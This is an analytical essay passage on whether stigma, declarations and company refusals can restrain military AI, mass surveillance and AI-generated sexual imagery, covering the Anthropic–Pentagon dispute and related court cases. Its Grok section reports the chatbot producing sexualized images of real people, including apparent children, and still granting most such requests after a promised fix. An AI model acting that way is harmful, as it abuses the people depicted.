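Governments have occasionally condemned particular uses of AI. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It opposes using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (official ratings of citizens' behavior). China voted for it while running the world's largest network of state cameras, and has faced no visible consequences for the contradiction. Unlike most declarations, the recommendation identifies specific uses as unacceptable, but almost nobody has tried to shame a government for violating it.

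In September 2025, campaigners asked governments to go further. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and several former heads of state. They wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what people must never do with them. Their suggestions included bans on letting AI control nuclear weapons and on building AI that can copy itself without permission.

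The signatories left the choice of red lines to governments. This probably made it easier for people with different worries to sign, much as the governments in Oslo promised to ban cluster munitions before agreeing on which ones. Leaving the choice open also gave the public nothing specific to find abhorrent. Two days after Ressa's speech, the White House's science adviser told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. That November, according to Deccan Herald, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI despite the American position. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on any red lines.

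The other attempt, a statement the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called specifically for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be built safely and the public strongly supported building them. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. No government adopted the ban. The institute's 2023 letter had asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. It also attracted thousands of signatures but, as Dasdan notes, produced no pause.

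The campaign has since lost some control over how the word "superintelligence" is used. In September 2026 the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent used the abbreviation "SI" throughout his remarks on military decisions. Campaigners had worked to make superintelligence sound like something no responsible government would build. If officials now use the word for any chatbot, a demand to ban it will be harder to understand and even harder to support.

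### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed the newest agreement. On November 30, 2026, he told a parliamentary committee that AI could soon begin to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that countries must "draw a line in the sand". Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

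- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Most of this is again good practice, but the first guardrail could support a stigma against operating without a safeguard. A layperson could recognize that it is reckless for a company or government to let an AI system redesign itself with nobody able to stop it. To make that shameful, the G20 would have to turn the guardrail into a promise never to run such a system. Burnham's line in the sand sounds like such a promise, but his government has not yet published any text for countries to sign.

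The plan is politically difficult. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks that it needs the support of the United States and China. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. In Shenzhen, less than two weeks before Burnham spoke, Trump had rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In September, under the American presidency, the G20 had also produced its own compact, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which begins with AI's promise to "power a new era of industry".

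Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Belgium helped the landmine campaign by banning mines first. A British law against running self-improving AI without human control would likewise make it easier to ask why other countries lacked one.

### The four tests

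None of these declarations has led a government to give up an AI capability it is known to have wanted. The strongest candidate is the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine, so they give up little by making the promise. The restraint is also older than the promise. In the 1980s, Soviet designers reportedly considered a fully automatic retaliation system but decided to keep a small crew of officers in it.

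Most governments advertise their military AI. The one exception is letting software choose whom to kill, which armies and arms makers have denied when accused of it. Ukraine's stated policy is that humans make the final decisions. These statements suggest that governments expect condemnation if they let a machine decide to kill. The declarations may have reinforced that expectation, but they probably did not create it, because it was already part of the campaign against autonomous weapons ten years earlier.

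No state seems to have faced a penalty for breaking a declaration on AI or refusing to sign one. The United States wrote the 2023 declaration on military AI but declined to endorse the A Coruña text three years later. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because it thought the text contained too little about national security, and it can still propose to lead the next agreement.

Ukraine is the best available test of restraint when the need for automation is high. Dasdan cites one account in which about nine in ten exploding-drone strikes fail because of jamming or because the target is out of range, so the pressure to automate is intense. Ukraine's official policy still requires human control, but the country has automated much of the work around the final decision. Technical limits may explain why it has gone no further.

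### When the forbidden thing is also admired

Dasdan offers a reason to expect little from declarations. In his comparison of AI with older weapons, first published in December 2025, he rates the reputational damage from chemical and biological weapons as high, because they are taboo. He rates it as mixed for nuclear weapons, which bring both stigma and prestige, and low for AI, because leading in AI brings prestige. On this view, a government that holds back looks weak instead of decent. Dasdan adds that AI has no close substitute and that the same advances serve both armies and businesses, so a government cannot easily renounce the military uses and keep the civilian ones.

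A simple game shows how prestige increases the strength a stigma would need. Suppose two governments each choose whether to restrain or accelerate their AI programs. Each gets 3 points if both restrain and 2 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each government does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. Yet both would do better if both restrained than if both accelerated.

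Now suppose that stigma takes *s* points from any government that accelerates. If *s* is between 1 and 2, a government does better to restrain when it expects its rival to restrain, but it still accelerates if it expects its rival to. If *s* is more than 2, it does better to restrain whatever its rival does. If accelerating also brings *p* points of prestige, the thresholds rise to 1 + *p* and 2 + *p*. A stigma strong enough to stop governments from accelerating work on an unglamorous weapon can therefore be too weak to stop them when the weapon is admired.

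The middle case is more hopeful, because each government would restrain itself if it trusted the other to do the same. Dasdan acknowledges that some researchers think the race to superintelligence already fits this case. If they are right, a declaration could help without any stigma, provided each side could check that the other was keeping it. On Dasdan's own reading, a declaration with no penalty attached changes nothing.

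One good reply to the argument from prestige is that Dasdan's ratings describe how earlier campaigns ended, not how they began. Gas still had powerful defenders in the early 1920s, as small nuclear weapons did in 1953, and a table drawn up in either period would have shown a much lower reputational cost. Early agreements on those weapons were weak too. By Dasdan's dates, 78 years passed between the first large gas attack in 1915 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993.

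The second reply is that a field can keep its prestige while one use of it becomes disgraceful. Fritz Haber directed Germany's gas program in the First World War and then received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making ammonia from the nitrogen in air. Chemistry remained admired even as poison gas became disgraceful. Similarly, people could stigmatize letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons without thinking less of AI.

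These replies show that prestige does not rule out a stigma, but they do not show that the existing declarations are a promising start. In the Hague promise of 1899, governments named a particular thing they would not do, and few of the AI declarations do that. The bans on gas came after its use, so governments could learn from its effects, while an agreement on the most dangerous AI would have to come before anyone deployed it. Dasdan thinks this leaves less time than governments had with gas or nuclear weapons, though he calls that a conjecture.

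In a June 2026 paper, Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at an American national laboratory, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control because diplomats lack the tools to check promises about AI. American and Soviet negotiators once had to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside, so experts built a detector that measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. No comparable measurement can yet show that an AI model will not escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to develop such methods, to test whether limits on computing power would make military AI safer, and to meet with rivals' experts, as nuclear scientists did at the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War.

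They accept the usual objections that inspections can expose a country's weaknesses and that dual-use technologies are hard to inspect. They also admit that it may be too early for formal limits, and suggest that governments could start by sharing information about their systems. One of their ideas is attractive even without inspections or shame. Each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in charge of their weapons, because even an enemy's officers are safer than an enemy's unsupervised software.

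Fujimoto and Benz's proposal is more useful for checking whether promises are kept than for creating a stigma. Nuclear arms control, their main model, worked mostly by limiting the number of weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026. The ban on blinding lasers is a closer precedent for a stigma, because the experts behind it named a specific injury to prevent. Fujimoto and Benz don't specify which AI capabilities governments should prohibit.

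## Can companies and engineers enforce a stigma?

Governments have given up very little AI that they wanted, but they buy much of it from private companies, which can refuse to sell. A company can do this without a treaty, inspectors or an agreed definition, but its refusal restrains a government only if nobody else will supply the same thing.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google supplied some of the software under a contract worth at least $15 million. When its employees found out in early 2018, about 4,000 signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. A week later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or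 for surveillance that violates international norms.

The protest changed what Google did, probably because skilled AI engineers were scarce and could easily find other jobs, while the contract was tiny beside the company's sales. But the data company Palantir took over much of the work on Maven. In 2024 it won a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the contract's ceiling rose to about $1.3 billion. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Maven among the military AI systems already in use. Google's departure may have delayed the project, but the armed forces still got the system.

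### Pledges that did not last

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then dropped those words, kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work fitted its mission. According to *The Intercept*, the old ban had not stopped Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, from pitching OpenAI's image generator to the Pentagon in October 2023.

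Meta's license for Llama, its open-weight model, also prohibited military use. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army published work on ChatBIT, a military assistant they had built from a copy of Llama. Meta called this use unauthorized but could not take the copy back. Days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies and their contractors.

Google deleted its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Two of its executives explained that democracies should lead in AI and companies should work with governments that share their values. By then the Pentagon had plenty of willing suppliers, and Google evidently wanted to be one of them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that *The Intercept* obtained by suing the government. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI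 and xAI each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the armed forces, for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have lost a major customer by withdrawing its pledge. The pledges were also poor evidence of restraint while they lasted, because a ban on military work costs a company little before it has military customers and much more once its rivals have them.

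### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's refusal in 2026 is a better test, because the company already had the contract and stood to lose it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company let them use it to analyze foreign intelligence and even to conduct offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

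In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet wage such warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first argument has the weakness that Rosert and Sauer found in the early campaign against killer robots, since it will no longer apply once the software is reliable enough.

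On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" and gave him three days to agree. If he didn't, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke a law that could force it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

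Anthropic and the department were fighting over a promise that Anthropic could not have enforced. The company had no way to see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. If the department had accepted the two limits and then secretly ignored them, Anthropic would probably not have found out.

### Who took the work?

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said that the company shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI wanted to enforce them partly by keeping its models in the cloud and off devices such as autonomous weapons, and by having researchers with security clearances track the military's use of the models, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists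 three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that the contract protects less than OpenAI claimed, especially on surveillance. The published wording allowed "all lawful purposes", so the limits depended heavily on what existing law forbade. Altman soon conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added language on domestic surveillance. In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported on contract papers in which the department asked for "minimal refusal rates".

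Employees at rival companies saw that their own employers could undo Anthropic's refusal. In an open letter titled "We will not be divided", they asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" (quoted in The Decoder). Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 signatures from the two companies. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, resigned over the Pentagon deal. The Decoder also reports that more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Gemini.

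Google signed anyway. It was one of eight companies in the classified-network agreements that the Pentagon announced on May 1, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a researcher who fought the deal from inside, recounts that senior managers had insisted Google would not cave, and that the company then signed quietly. Dean had personally backed Anthropic in a court brief, but this did not change the outcome. A Google director left in June with the complaint given in the title of Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*.

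The 2018 protest at Google succeeded, but a 2026 protest there over much the same issue failed. By then Google was competing for a market its rivals had already entered, and it had just seen the government try to cut a competitor off from every defense contractor. A few resignations were a minor loss compared with those risks.

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than half a year. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, said in September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models. Michael said some users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The Korean outlet iNews24, citing the BBC, reports that the removal overran its end-of-August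 deadline because Claude was built into so many systems. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael and Sankar both had reason to make the change sound easy, but the department now has several suppliers, so the next company to refuse will have less leverage than Anthropic had.

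| Company | What it refused | Who supplied it instead | What became of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | AI for drone video, then weapons | Palantir and others | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| OpenAI, until 2024 | All military use | Microsoft had already pitched its models | Withdrawn in 2024 |
| Meta, until 2024 | Military use of Llama | Chinese researchers used a copy | Lifted for American agencies |
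| Anthropic, 2026 | Mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare | OpenAI, xAI, Google | Still in force |

### What did the refusal restrain?

The Pentagon said during the dispute that it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic refused. If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have prevented nothing in the short run, and the Pentagon was fighting for the principle that suppliers should have no say in how their products are used. If it is false, other suppliers can now provide what Anthropic would not, within whatever limits their contracts actually impose.

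The uses Anthropic accepted may matter more than those it refused. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. He denied that AI picks the targets. Claude had been part of the Palantir system that the Pentagon uses for this kind of work, and Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. So the company's stigma applied to machines that kill without supervision, but not to software that helps one person plan 1,000 strikes.

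OpenAI's conduct is the best sign that the stigma exists. It took the contract but still felt it had to promise not to do the two things Anthropic had refused to do. Some of the public seemed to care too. Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at several times the usual rate that weekend, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Customers who switch chatbots are at least a little like third parties who punish a violator, though the surge is better evidence of how people choose a chatbot than of whether they will hold a grudge.

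### Who gets the mark?

The government also used stigma against Anthropic, the company that refused. In Adler-Nissen's terms, it labeled the company, tied the label to a stereotype ("radical left, woke"), separated the company from patriotic suppliers and tried to make others shun it. The law Hegseth cited was written for saboteurs, and the department's instructions under an earlier version of the law described them as foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

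On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. She noted that the department had never explained how Anthropic could sabotage a model it had no access to, and that Michael had written to Amodei "I think we are very close here" a day after the formal designation. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. Even when a court stops a government from punishing a company's refusal, the government can still seek the same capability elsewhere.

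On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the department's second designation, made under a different law. According to ABC News, the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, and Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list the case as ongoing in November.

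Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, which holds that a military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Michael told the court that Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions, but that officers would have had to call the company in real time to get one. If that was the offer, a commander would have good reason to dislike it. Voters also have no say in who runs Anthropic, though they can remove a president. But this is an argument for buying from another supplier, which the department could always do, and it does little to justify a ban on the company's business with every military contractor.

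### A taboo that needs no campaign

Armies can justify what they buy, but almost nobody defends sexual images of children or sexual images of real people made without their consent. The software that makes these images is widely available. Intermediaries do not have to persuade anyone that the images are wrong, so private refusal should work most easily here.

In April 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and other AI developers agreed with the child protection group Thorn to keep child abuse material out of their training data and to test whether their models could be used to produce it. Four months earlier, Stanford researchers had found more than a thousand verified images of child abuse in a public collection that developers had used to train image models.

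Hosts and payment firms have had some clear successes. In May 2025 the largest website for sexual deepfakes closed after a company it depended on withdrew its service. That month, pressure from payment companies led Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, to ban models made to imitate real people. But within about two months, the news site 404 Media found thousands of these models on another large host. Users had saved copies and uploaded them again.

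Other intermediaries were slow to act. *Indicator*, a publication about digital deception, studied 85 sites that offer to "undress" people in photographs and found in July 2025 that they drew about 18.5 million visitors a month. Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of the sites, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found about a hundred such apps in the Apple and Google stores, which take a share of many apps' sales. The two companies removed dozens of them after the group and reporters asked about them. Store rules already prohibited the apps, so the problem was poor checking more than a lack of stigma.

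### Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs other people had posted. Grok often did so and published the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate depends on the group's own judgment of what counts as sexualized, and many of the images showed people in swimwear. Even so, a mainstream company was producing large numbers of the kind of images that small, disreputable sites had been selling.

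The reaction was much faster than after any cyber attack. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two weeks. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations, as did California's attorney general. X first limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse, and then said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters tested Grok after that, and it still granted most of their requests.

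Third parties with money at stake behaved differently. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and neither company did. Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, announced a $20 billion fundraising round in the first week of January. On January 12, at the height of the scandal over Grok having too few limits, Hegseth said that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks. Within weeks, the Pentagon had dropped Anthropic, which makes Claude, for insisting on two limits. By the fall, Grok was one of the models that had replaced Claude.

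However, X could change Grok for all its users at once, because the model runs on the company's own computers. Nobody could have done that to a model that people had already downloaded. Pressure on this one company had some effect within three weeks.

### Did the volume fall?

Legislators have added penalties. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a complaint. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create such images or ask someone to create them, even if nobody publishes them. Britain also proposed to criminalize possessing AI tools designed to make images of child abuse. That comes close to banning an object, which is usually hard to do with software, but it can work here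 because a tool built only for this purpose has no harmless use. The proposal doesn't cover general image models because they do have harmless uses.

The figures so far show no decline. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material and gets it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Most of that increase must come from better video software, and the charity can count only what it finds. Reports to the American clearinghouse for such material also rose, from 67,000 connected with AI in all of 2024 to 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Those reports are a poor measure of new images because most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had searched its own training data. The taboo has not stopped growth while the tools were getting better and cheaper, though no count can measure how many more images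 there would have been without it.

Open-weight models make a stigma harder for companies to enforce. Stability AI released its first widely used image model in August 2022, and anyone could download it. Within months the company filtered sexual material out of the training data for a later version, but people who preferred the old one kept it, and others retrained it for their own purposes. A person can still run a saved copy at home, without paying anyone, after a host deletes the model from its site, a payment firm stops serving a shop, or Apple removes an app.

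When intermediaries refuse service, they still reduce the number of users and therefore the number of victims. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate is far more likely to use an app than to set up a model, and each site that closes removes an easy option. Intermediaries have the most influence over casual users and almost none over committed offenders.

### Shaming the developer

Another approach is to stigmatize the companies that build a dangerous capability, before anyone can copy it. On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within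 a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Next Web noted that the statement came just before the company's planned sale of shares to the public, when investors might be listening.

Anthropic has long answered this charge by saying that powerful AI is coming whatever it does, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. When defending its decision to drop the pause, it similarly argued that stopping alone would do little if rivals carried on. In a November 24 Axios report about employees' fears of their companies' strongest unreleased models, Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

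Anthropic's answer on pausing is hard to reconcile with its conduct toward the Pentagon, since it refused military work that OpenAI was likely to take. A defender could say the cases differ because a company can give up one contract and stay at the front of the field, but cannot stop training and stay there. That distinction is fair, but it also means Anthropic will refuse only when it can do so without falling behind, as its critics suspect.

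The statement's signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to share a single objection. Some want Anthropic to stop, while others seem mainly to resent being lectured by a company that does what it warns against. A stigma against hypocrisy is easier to start than one against a capability, but a company can escape it merely by giving fewer warnings and making fewer promises, as Google did when it deleted its pledge on weapons. Critics also have much less to quote against developers that never promised anything. It is too early to know whether Anthropic has lost a customer, an investor or an engineer because of the statement.

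### When refusal works

A refusal restrains a customer only while every capable supplier joins it. If eight companies could do a job and each were 90 percent likely to refuse, independently of the others, the chance that all eight would refuse would be about 43 percent. With three companies it would be 73 percent. The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the joint letter tried to make the companies' decisions depend on each other, so that no company would refuse alone. They failed partly because the first company to defect gained the contract and the last to hold out was blacklisted.

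Suppliers can also enforce a stigma more easily when customers need them continuously. Spyware customers need a steady supply of new exploits. Websites need constant hosting, which is why the deepfake site closed as soon as one provider left. Grok's users depend on xAI's computers. The Pentagon depended on Claude enough for the change to take months, but a copy already on its networks would have kept working even if Anthropic objected.

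Finally, a stigma can constrain a company only if people the company needs care about it. In 2018, those people were Google's engineers. For Paragon, the spyware seller that dropped Italy, they were potential American customers. In the Anthropic dispute, employees and app users cared most, but Google and OpenAI gave them less weight than the Pentagon. Payment firms may be the most promising allies because there are few of them, they serve almost everybody, and each loses little business by dropping one disreputable customer. They acted against Civitai without a new law. But they have no particular expertise in deciding what deserves stigma, and they have also cut off lawful businesses that merely embarrassed them.
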